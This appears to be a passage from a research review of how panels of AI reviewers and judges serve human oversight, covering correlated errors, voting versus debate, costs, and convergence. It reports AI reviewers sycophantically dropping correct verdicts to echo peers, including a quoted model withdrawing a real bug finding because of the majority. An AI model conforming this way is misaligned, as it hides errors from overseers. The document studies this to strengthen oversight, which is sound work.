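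Models from the same company shared more errors, but the effect was modest. With other factors held constant, being from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points in the first set and 2.2 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs.

Kohli similarly found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair was a judge from Anthropic and one from Google. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel's 2.18.

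Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only 1.4 effective votes. The correlation estimate is based on roughly 30 errors per model, and its margin of error runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Errors were about as correlated among strong models from different providers (0.42) as among three models from Google (0.40).

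Mixing strong models with weaker ones made more difference. The errors of strong models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models also made more errors, and accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong models from different providers did better on their own, at 93.3%.

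A formula for two reviewers shows why lower correlation may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, then

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty code changes. If their errors were independent, 1% of faulty changes would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% would. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Reducing each reviewer's miss rate to 7% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 2.8%.

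Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. When they paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between the two models fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An overseer choosing a second reviewer should therefore give at least as much weight to its accuracy as to which company made it.

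### What silence is worth

If every reviewer makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to detect. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) gives an example from a debating contest for AI systems. A user argued that the Earth is not flat, and the system agreed when it was supposed to argue back. Human annotators failed its reply on all four criteria, but six AI judges from three providers all passed it on every one.

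Unanimity still lowers the chance of error, but how much depends on the panel. On Kohli's sentence pairs, it lowered the chance from 28% to 9.1%, though independent judges would have been wrong in only about 0.02% of unanimous cases. On Shu's 291 easier programs, unanimity lowered the chance of error only from 8.2% to 7.0%.

Requiring a unanimous vote to accept makes a panel stricter. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs with a reference solution available. When two votes were enough to pass a proof, human graders had failed 26% of the proofs the panel passed. When all three models had to agree, that figure fell to 14%, but the share of good proofs the panel passed also fell, from 91% to 78%.

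An overseer also needs to know how often the reviewers all miss the same problem. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched company filings for numerical limits set by lenders, and other models then read a sample of the filings in full. These readers found a limit in 138 of the 140 filings that all four systems had flagged, and in 16 of the 220 that none had flagged. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the study estimated that about 5% of the filings no system flagged did contain a limit. Because most of the unflagged filings had no limit, even this low error rate meant that all four systems missed about one in eight of the filings that had one. Similarly, if most code changes are sound, reviewers can be wrong in only a small share of their unanimous approvals and still miss a large share of the bugs.

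Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. The overseer asks each reviewer separately about two opposite claims, such as "this code can charge a customer twice" and "this code can never charge a customer twice". Exactly one is true, so two reviewers who accept both have accepted the same false claim. In the models' written answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The check missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which left no contradiction to find. To catch an error like that in the payment code, the overseer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a test with a slow bank.

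## Whether exchanging arguments makes a panel more accurate, and at what cost

A panel that debates will often beat a single model because it has more votes, even if the discussion adds nothing. To find out what the discussion adds, we have to compare the panel's majority votes before and after the debate.

### A debate that changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate as an exchange of answers. Each reviewer holds a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count. If a reviewer of the payment code has a count of 3 for "faulty", the correct answer, and 2 for "sound", its belief in "faulty" is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

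The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of answer probabilities. The reviewer draws one set at random and uses those probabilities to draw its answer. Overall, the chance of each answer equals its share of the counts, so this reviewer answers "faulty" 60% of the time. The randomness represents a language model's tendency to give different answers to the same prompt. The reviewer then reads its peers' answers and, for each one, adds 1 to the matching count.

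Suppose it hears from one peer that has the same belief. If the peer says "faulty", the counts become 4 and 2, and the reviewer's belief rises to 0.667. If the peer says "sound", they become 3 and 3, and it falls to 0.5. The first happens 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the average new belief is

0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

The same is true of any counts. If a reviewer has belief p and a total count of s, and hears from n peers whose average belief is also p, it can expect np right answers:

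expected new belief = (sp + np) ÷ (s + n) = p

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but the expected amount after the next bet is always what the gambler has now. Choi and colleagues proved that a reviewer's belief is a martingale whenever its peers' average belief equals its own. This always holds if the reviewers start with identical counts and everyone hears everyone.

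Agreement still grows. Suppose five reviewers each start with counts of 3 for "faulty" and 2 against, and after each round they add all five answers, including their own, to their counts. They are unanimous in the first round 8.8% of the time. If four of them say "faulty", everyone's counts become 7 and 3, and all five are more likely to say "faulty" next time. Averaged over every possible first round, the chance of unanimity in the second is 12.3%, but each reviewer is still right 60% of the time.

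The majority vote's accuracy falls slightly, from 68.3% to 66.7%. Voting works because independent errors tend to cancel out, and the reviewers are less independent now that the same five answers have influenced them all. At the extreme, if everyone copied one randomly chosen reviewer, the panel would always be unanimous and would be right 60% of the time.

When two reviewers differ in ability but are equally easy to sway, trading answers lowers the better one's expected belief by as much as it raises the weaker one's. If a reviewer with counts of 4 and 1 trades answers with one that has counts of 3 and 2, their expected beliefs go from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.767 and 0.633, and the average stays at 0.7. If the better reviewer is also harder to sway, the average rises. With counts of 16 and 4, its belief would barely change after one answer, and the average would be about 0.71.

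*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if reviewers give more weight to confident peers and confident peers are more often right. But the second condition is hard to meet. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked three small models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before any debate. Between 78% and 96% of the ratings were exactly 100, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was between 0.02 and 0.17.

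### Voting and debating on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested their prediction with panels of five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. These are the average accuracies when every reviewer saw all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
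|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Five models, majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The effect of debate varied by benchmark, which the averages don't show. Qwen's two-round debates scored 76% on arithmetic, against 99% for the vote, and did somewhat worse than the vote on school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks they averaged 70.3%, slightly above the vote's 69.1%. Llama's debates trailed the vote even on those five. When three copies of GPT-4 debated for three rounds on four benchmarks, their accuracy ended between 1.5 percentage points below the vote and 0.6 above it.

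Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of individual reviewers over five rounds and described it as essentially flat, as the model predicts. That fits most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, single copies of Qwen working alone had averaged 81.4%, but accuracy was already down to 54.0% in round 1. This suggests that the first exchange substantially lowered accuracy, whereas a martingale would leave it unchanged on average.

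Three changes to the debate rules were meant to steer reviewers towards the right answer. Under the first, any reviewer that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average accuracy rose as high as 83.6%, compared with 76.9% from voting without debate. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows how much accuracy a panel loses when correct reviewers abandon their answers. The other two rules used the previous round's majority as a stand-in for the truth. Under one, reviewers kept any answer that matched the majority, and under the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but the best average was about 76.3%, just short of the vote.

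### A proof that debate beats a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Their theorem is that the answer after debate is more likely to be right than the majority answer from the first round.

In their model, a question has several possible interpretations, which they call latent concepts, and one of them is true. Each reviewer treats its peers' responses as independent evidence about which interpretation that is. By Bayes' rule, its belief in an interpretation is proportional to

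prior belief × probability of the question under that interpretation × probability of each response under it

Suppose some reviewers of the payment code assume that the bank always replies in time, and one considers that it might not. A review that traces a slow reply through the retry loop is more likely to come from someone who thinks the bank might reply late. Anyone who reads it should therefore shift towards that view, which leads to the right verdict.

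The crucial assumption is that at least one first-round response is more probable under the true interpretation than under any other. In Choi and colleagues' model, right and wrong answers each add 1 to a count, whereas in Hu and colleagues' model a correct response can have more influence because its content is evidence for the truth. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, consider the two results compatible, since debate can be neutral among interchangeable reviewers and still help when one reviewer contributes something the others can recognise as better.

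However, a panel with one good response can still favour a false interpretation. Suppose one review is three times as likely under the true interpretation as under a false one, while each of the other four is twice as likely under the false one. Together, the five reviews favour the false interpretation by 16 to 3. Hu and colleagues show that a round with a good response leads to better answers than a round without one, but their conclusion that accuracy must rise from each round to the next doesn't follow from this.

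The argument that debate beats voting has a larger gap. The proof assumes that the first-round majority is hardly more accurate than the average reviewer, and that the difference becomes negligible on large panels. The Condorcet jury theorem implies the opposite when reviewers' errors are independent. The majority of the five reviewers above is 8.3 percentage points more accurate than the average reviewer, and its lead grows with the size of the panel. The argument therefore shows at most that debate beats the average reviewer.

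Hu and colleagues' results favour debate more than Choi and colleagues' do. Panels of seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds, and debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained on all six benchmarks, by as much as 4.1 percentage points, while Llama 3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on one of them. Most of the differences are small compared with the standard errors, which range from about two to eight points. A ten-round debate also needs roughly ten times as many model calls as a vote.

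### Do reviewers learn from the arguments?

In Choi and colleagues' model, a reviewer cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this ability as a "private critique", which adjusts the reviewer's counts after it has read the debate. If the critique favours the truth on average, so does the debate. The paper describes training AI models to produce that tendency.

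Counting how often reviewers correct themselves after reading their peers is not a reliable test of this ability. Reviewers who ignore every argument and adopt the majority answer will also correct more errors than they introduce, as long as majorities are usually right. In the five-reviewer example, this would raise each reviewer's accuracy from 60% to 68.3%, the same accuracy the overseer could have had by counting the votes.

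Overturning a wrong majority is better evidence that arguments help, since reviewers can't do it by following the majority. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among small models overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities when the reviewers were alike and 63.7% when they were mixed. Good arguments could explain this, although some reviewers might have changed their answers at random. Either way, three reviewers debating for three rounds did no better than a majority vote over nine independent answers, so the two rounds of argument helped about as much as six extra votes would have.

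Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a more direct test with panels of ten copies of a small model. They compared reviewers who read their peers' reasoning about the problem with reviewers who read reasoning about different problems. On GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% with the relevant reasoning and 63.2% with the irrelevant reasoning. Panels did better with relevant reasoning in only one of six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.3 percentage points. The irrelevant solutions might have taught the reviewers some useful methods, and the reviewers saw only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning. Even so, they probably learned little from one another's arguments.

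In all of these experiments, every reviewer had the same question, so no peer could supply a missing fact. Debate can help more when reviewers have different evidence, as the models in Gao's staffing experiment did.

The effect of debate may also depend on what the panel produces. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the martingale proof requires a fixed list of answers and reviewers who update by counting them. Neither condition holds when a panel writes something, so debate could improve a written list of defects even if it does nothing for a yes-or-no verdict. Choi and colleagues found little sign of improvement when they tested debate on 30 news summaries. The quality scores barely changed from round to round.

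### When a weaker reviewer joins

A panel of different models should gain more from debate, since a weak reviewer can read a strong one's reasoning. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Over two rounds of debate, the groups answered common-sense questions, exam questions from many subjects and school mathematics problems.

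Seven of the groups were mixed. In 15 of their 21 results, the majority vote was less accurate after debate than before. On the common-sense questions, every group got worse. These are some of the results.

| Group | Questions | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | Exams | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | Exams | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | Exams | 40.0% | 28.0% |
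| One of each | Exams | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | Mathematics | 88.4% | 92.8% |

The group of one Llama and two Mistrals finished below the 34.0% that a Mistral scored alone. The last two groups in the table improved, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on the exams and 93.2% on the mathematics. Mixed groups that included GPT-4o-mini beat that model alone only once in 15 comparisons. An overseer who knows which model is best may do better using it alone than having it debate weaker ones.

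In Choi and colleagues' model, the strong reviewer loses as much accuracy as the weak reviewer gains. Wynn and colleagues found a worse result: when reviewers changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other reviewer shared it, which is when keeping it would help the panel most. Telling the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer didn't reduce these harmful changes, and in many cases increased them. The pattern looks like conformity, but Wynn and colleagues also found large differences between models and between types of question, and doubt that any single cause explains it.

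### What a debate costs

The cost of a debate depends more on reading than on writing. Suppose n reviewers give first-round verdicts and then have R rounds of exchange, in which each rereads its own last review and everyone else's. The panel needs

model calls = n × (R + 1)

reviews read = n² × R

The number of reviews read grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the number of reviewers. Yoa and colleagues derive the same growth rate for debates in which everyone reads everyone else.

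For example, suppose the payment code is 2,000 tokens long and each review is 400. With five reviewers and two rounds of exchange, the models make 15 calls. They read the code once per call (30,000 tokens), read 50 reviews (20,000) and write 15 (6,000), for a total of 56,000 tokens. A first-round vote alone takes 12,000. With ten reviewers, the debate would take 152,000 tokens. With five reviewers and four rounds of exchange, it would take 100,000, or 160,000 if each reviewer reread the whole transcript each round.

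Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how this reading affects accuracy. They compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each of the ten copies rereads and revises only its own answer. Both methods used three rounds and ended with a vote, so they required the same number of calls. The tests included MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult exam questions, mainly in science, mathematics and logic.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, self-correction | Accuracy, debate | Tokens per problem, self-correction | Tokens per problem, debate |
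|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 58.8% | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.3% | 5,335 | 17,809 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6,170 | 17,401 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 65.3% | 62.0% | 12,831 | 28,631 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7,009 | 18,723 |

Debate was less accurate in every row and used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens, although Llama's differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Ministral's sharp drop in accuracy on GSM-Hard came partly from reviewers giving up correct answers. In 56 of the 100 examined cases that Ministral solved by self-correction but not by debate, most of the debating reviewers had been right in the first round.

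Nearly all of the extra tokens in debate were read rather than written. On GSM-Hard, Qwen wrote about the same amount in debate as in self-correction, but read 15,812 tokens per problem instead of 3,060. If a provider charged a quarter as much for tokens read as for tokens written, debate would cost about twice as much as self-correction rather than 3.4 times as much. The overseer can also limit the reading by showing each reviewer fewer peers. When each Qwen reviewer saw two peers instead of nine, the total fell to 8,251 tokens and accuracy was 59.7%, but self-correction still used fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate.

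A single model sometimes did even better when it had a larger output limit and was told to check its work. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with one copy of Qwen, which scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens per problem, while the debating panel scored 60.7% using 28 times as many. But the same instructions lowered Ministral's score on GSM-Hard from 24.7% to 18.7%, so an overseer would have to test them on the model in question.

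### The same budget spent on votes

An overseer could also use the tokens for more first-round reviews. The 56,000 tokens in the payment code example would be enough for 23 independent reviews instead of a debate among five reviewers. If the models make the same mistakes, the extra reviews would add less than their number suggests, but they only need to add more than the debate does.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with a vote among nine answers, where both methods wrote the same number of tokens. Debate had beaten a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks, but it had no advantage over the vote. Because debate involved more rereading, it still used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

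*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with self-consistency, which means sampling several answers independently and taking the most common one. It counted the tokens debaters used to read each other's output as part of the token budget. At equal budgets, self-consistency was at least as accurate in 93% of 980 comparisons, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small budgets, because tokens used for reading left fewer for reasoning, and it almost vanished with large budgets.

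*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports slightly better results for debate, which was a little more accurate than voting on average. The difference was small because debate fixed many cases but spoiled many others. An overseer could gain much more by holding debates only where they would help, but the votes cast beforehand could be used to identify only where a debate would be harmless, not where it would be useful.

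## How reviewers come to agree without being persuaded

Debate leads reviewers to agree far more often than it leads them to the right answer. Suppose the only reviewer who objected to the payment code drops the objection. The other four may have shown that the objection was mistaken, or the reviewer may have copied them because they were the majority. It may also have changed its mind on rereading the code, as it would have without seeing the other reviews. The log looks much the same in all three cases, but researchers have begun to tell them apart by changing what reviewers see between rounds.

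### Agreeing for the sake of agreement

Sycophancy usually means a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user even when the user is wrong. Yao and colleagues extended the idea to debates, where they define it as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony with another agent ahead of its own job. In mutual sycophancy, reviewers adopt each other's answers in order to agree, not because of the evidence.

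This definition depends on why a reviewer changed its answer, which a log doesn't record. Yao and colleagues therefore used three indirect measures. Two of them start from debates in which the reviewers disagree and at least one is right.

disagreement collapse rate = (such debates that fail to end in correct consensus) ÷ (all such debates)

negative agreement rate = (rounds that start in this state and end with no reviewer right) ÷ (all rounds that start in this state)

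The third measure is a sycophancy score from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the debate and grades how much a reviewer echoes each of its peers instead of reasoning independently. The score is the average of these grades over peers and rounds.

The collapse rate is a poor measure of sycophancy because it also counts debates that end in disagreement. Suppose 100 debates start with one reviewer right and one wrong. If 20 end in correct consensus, 30 in wrong consensus and 50 in disagreement, the collapse rate is 80%, even though the right reviewer gave way in only 30. If neither reviewer ever gave way, all 100 debates would end in disagreement and the rate would be 100%.

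When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated common-sense questions, the collapse rate was 81.7%. It fell to 41.3% when a judge chose between their answers, but a judge always picks an answer, so no debate could count as a failure for ending in disagreement. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 86.7%.

The negative agreement rate is more relevant to an overseer. It correlated at 0.90 with the sycophancy score across the common-sense debates, and Yao and colleagues conclude that reviewers who abandon right answers tend to do so by echoing their peers. However, the grader was instructed to look for answers that changed to match others, so the two measures partly count the same events.

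Yao and colleagues also gave each debater one of eight personalities, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy. The worst pairings usually included very agreeable debaters, and many of the best combined an agreeable debater with an independent one. Personality had a modest effect on accuracy. On common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% for two copies of Qwen and from 79.0% to 82.1% for Qwen paired with Llama 3.3-70B. Qwen alone scored 85.5%, higher than either pair did even with the best combination of personalities.

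### Seven models over three exchanges

Shu measured how quickly agreement forms. After the first-round votes, the seven models exchanged verdicts and reasons three times. These are the results for the 291 programs on which every model gave a readable verdict every time.

| Votes | Unanimous | Split four to three | Verdicts changed since the last vote | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 39.5% | 10 programs | | 24 |
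| After one exchange | 95.2% | 2 programs | 11.8% | 22 |
| After two | 98.6% | none | 0.7% | 22 |
| After three | 99.3% | none | 0.1% | 22 |

The first exchange produced 93% of the total rise in unanimity, so capping the number of rounds would do little to preserve disagreement unless reviewers skipped debate entirely. That exchange also corrected two majorities and made none wrong, but a change this small could be due to chance.

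The panel's errors became harder to find as the debate went on. In the first round, the panel was unanimous on 8 of its 24 errors. After three exchanges, it was unanimous on all 22 that remained. The likelihood ratio for unanimity rose from 0.83, which is weak evidence that the panel was right, to 1.01, which is no evidence. The panel still disagreed on only two programs, and the majority had judged both correctly.

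Outside evidence also stopped changing the result once the reviewers had talked. When Shu substituted the partial test result for each model's vote in turn, the first-round majority changed in 8 of 2,037 substitutions. These involved two programs, and every change was a correction. After any of the exchanges, no substitution changed the majority. An overseer who wants one test result to affect the outcome as a vote needs to add it before the reviewers talk.

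When models changed their verdicts after the first exchange, 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority they had been shown. Conformity could explain this, but so could models following only good arguments, because the first-round majority was right on 160 of the 176 programs that divided the panel.

### A second look without peers

Shu then repeated the first exchange under three other conditions. In one, the models saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasons. In another, they saw random verdicts with stock phrases as reasons. In the last, they saw nothing from their peers and were asked to look carefully a second time. The table covers the 280 programs with usable replies in every condition.

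| What each model saw | Unanimous afterwards | Share of the rise under full debate |
|---|---|---|
| First-round votes, for comparison | 43.2% | |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| No peers, only a request to look again | 83.6% | 80% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 92% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

About four-fifths of the convergence happened even without peers. The models changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in every condition. Much of the first-round disagreement apparently consisted of hasty verdicts that the models would revise when asked to look again. Since they tend to judge code alike, their revised verdicts often agreed. Sycophancy can't explain this part of the convergence, because the models had no peers to agree with.

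The remaining ten or so percentage points of unanimity came from seeing the peers' responses. Their verdicts added six points, and their reasons added another four. The content of the arguments contributed at most those four points, since adding reasons also made the prompts longer and changed their layout.

Some of the conformity was real. One model caught a bug in the first round, then withdrew its objection, citing the vote count but nothing in the code: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

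The random verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem for Shu's conclusion that models follow whatever labels they see. In that condition, 89.5% of changes were towards the random majority shown. But each random verdict had a 0.82 probability of being "correct", to match the real votes, so with six verdicts any majority is for "correct" about 99% of the time. Models that only became more lenient on a second look would have produced nearly the same figure. The gap between the second-look and real-verdict conditions is better evidence that labels matter.

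A second look, like a debate, removes most of the first-round disagreement, which is a drawback for an overseer. To preserve that disagreement, the overseer needs to save the votes reviewers cast before anyone asks them to reconsider.

### The programs that dropped out

Shu started with 600 programs but could follow only 291 to the end, because on each of the others at least one model's reply contained no readable verdict. Shu lost 277 of these in the first exchange. The panel had split four to three on 31.1% of those 277, compared with 3.7% of the programs that remained. The first-round majority had been right on 70.8% of the lost programs and 92.0% of the rest.

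Comparing all 600 first-round votes with the votes that remained after the exchange would show unanimity rising from 25.0% to 93.8%, which overestimates the effect of debate by about 13 points. Shu avoided this by using the same programs throughout, but this means the results describe mostly easy cases. Nobody knows whether the models would have converged as quickly on the programs that divided them most.

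One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% after one exchange. The pattern also appeared on 141 competition mathematics problems, where one exchange raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

An overseer shouldn't silently discard unreadable replies. On Shu's panel, they were concentrated among the programs that most needed checking, so a reviewer's repeated failure to give a verdict is an easily detected reason to run a test or ask a human.

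### Debate against solitary reflection

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used a similar control with three copies of a small model. In the debate condition, each copy read all three copies' responses before answering again. In the reflection condition, each copy read only its own responses, for the same number of rounds. They tested three models on 2,400 questions about knowledge, morals and safety, and scored accuracy on the questions that had a reference answer.

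| Model | Accuracy after debate, compared with the first-round vote | Unanimous errors after debate, compared with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +0.5 points (could be chance) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

Since both conditions gave the models the same number of chances to reconsider, the extra unanimous errors came from reading peers' responses. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the panel settled on the original majority's answer between 73% and 83% of the time.

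Peers mattered more in Batra and colleagues' study than on Shu's panel. Among groups that began split, 94% to 99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, but only about 36% after twelve rounds of reflecting alone. On Shu's panel, a single second look without peers removed about 71% of the splits. One likely reason is that Batra and colleagues sampled the answers, so copies that reflected alone could keep drifting apart, whereas Shu used a setting that nearly eliminates sampling noise. Another is that Shu's questions had only two possible answers. The share of convergence that needs no peers therefore depends on the panel, and an overseer would have to measure it.

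After the twelve rounds, three debating copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 effective votes, so the second and third opinions added almost nothing to the first. Copies that had reflected alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

### Answers that come before their reasons

A reviewer that changes its verdict usually explains why, and an overseer might read the explanation to judge whether an argument convinced it. Batra and colleagues found a problem with relying on these explanations. They took responses in which a model had changed its answer, stopped the model just after it had read its peers' responses, and forced it to choose an answer before it could write any reasoning.

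For Qwen, the forced choice matched the new answer in 65.4% of the changes made in debate, compared with 22.3% of those made in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. So in about half or more of the changes made in debate, the model already favoured its new answer before it wrote any support for it.

The result undermines the written explanation as evidence of why the model agreed. It also weakens Yao and colleagues' sycophancy score, because the grader looks for independent reasoning in that same text. It doesn't prove that the model copied, since a person can also see that an argument is right while reading it and explain why afterwards.

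Batra and colleagues also tested which part of a peer's message influences the reader most. They measured the ratio of the probability of the peer's answer to that of the reader's own previous answer. For Qwen, showing only the peer's final answer typically multiplied this ratio by 1.8, while showing only the reasoning, without the final line, multiplied it by 3.7. Reasoning also influenced Gemma more than the final answer did.

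This seems to conflict with Shu's finding that reasons added little, but the two experiments measured different things. Shu measured how much reasons add once a model has seen six verdicts, and cut each reason to 400 characters. Batra and colleagues measured the effects of the answer and the reasoning separately, and reasoning usually reveals the answer even without its last line. Reasoning can also be influential without being good. Bertalanič and Fortuna's panels mostly did no better with relevant reasoning than with reasoning about a different problem.

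The researchers also swapped the labels on two responses, so that a model saw a peer's text as its own earlier opinion and its own text as the peer's. The same text was more persuasive when labelled as the model's own, by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. These models still give way to their peers, but they favour their own opinions, as Cowen and Hanson say people do, which complicates the picture of models as eager to please.

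### Where the deference comes from

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute sycophancy largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the model learns to agree. But in *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that models from four families already gave way to peers when they had been trained only to predict text. Later training somewhat reduced this tendency. Changing how developers use human ratings may therefore not be enough to remove it.

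Prompts also affect whether debaters agree. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept the debate rules the same but added a description of how the debaters relate to each other. One version described influence, meaning how each model responds to the others' opinions and proposals. Three open-weight models from different companies answered 1,000 difficult exam questions, with their relations described as either all negative or all positive. The debates that began in disagreement ended as follows:

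| Ending | All relations negative | All relations positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Wrong consensus | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Still split | 66.2% | 23.1% |

Describing relations as positive rather than negative doubled correct consensus and nearly tripled wrong consensus. An overseer who trusted every consensus would have been wrong 33% of the time with the negative description and 42% with the positive one.

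With the positive description, panels that started with a correct two-to-one majority ended in wrong consensus about as rarely as before (1.9%, compared with 2.8%). Most of the additional wrong consensuses must therefore have come from panels without a correct majority, which were already likely to give a wrong answer. As on Shu's panel, the main loss was the disagreement that would have warned the overseer.

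The effect was not consistent across models. When the researchers repeated the comparison with three GPT models, positive relations raised consensus on factual questions in only one of six cases. Making the panel hostile isn't the solution either, because negative relations made the open-weight team less accurate than positive relations did. The safest choice was to say nothing about relations. Compared with no description, describing all relations as positive lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, and describing them all as neutral lowered it in all 12. An overseer who tells reviewers to be good colleagues, or to be tough on each other, should first check how that affects their accuracy.

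Sycophancy can waste effort as well as hide errors. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang report in *CONSENSAGENT* that agents that reinforce each other's responses instead of examining them may need extra rounds to reach consensus.

### Telling reviewers whom to trust

If some reviewers give way more easily than others, their peers could give their verdicts less weight. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) tried this with six small models in *Too Polite to Disagree*. In each discussion, a user claimed that a wrong answer to an exam question was right, and the models had to say whether the user was correct. The models then read each other's verdicts and answered again over several rounds.

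Before the discussions, the researchers measured how often each model, working alone, endorsed a user's wrong answer. They turned the results into labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic" and showed every model its peers' labels. With the labels, the final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often than without them. On 15 new subjects, the same labels raised accuracy by 14 points. Accuracy rose over the course of the discussions with labels but fell in those without.

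Batra and colleagues' results suggest why labels might work. Their models gave more weight to a peer described as having a strong record on similar questions than to one with a poor record. The record mattered more than status in all three models, and a peer described as a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than one with no description.

The experiment has a serious limitation, however. The user was always wrong, so a model could have scored 100% by rejecting every claim. The explanation of the labels included the phrase "the user's incorrect stance", which might have encouraged models to do that. Random labels also tended to reduce sycophancy, though by less than real ones, so part of the benefit probably came from just raising the subject. An overseer would need to know whether labelled reviewers still accept true claims.

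The labels also measured deference to a user, and a reviewer that resists users might still defer to other reviewers. A record of which reviewers had abandoned correct verdicts would be more relevant to a code review panel, but it would take longer to collect because someone has to establish which verdicts were correct.

### Leaving the check to someone else

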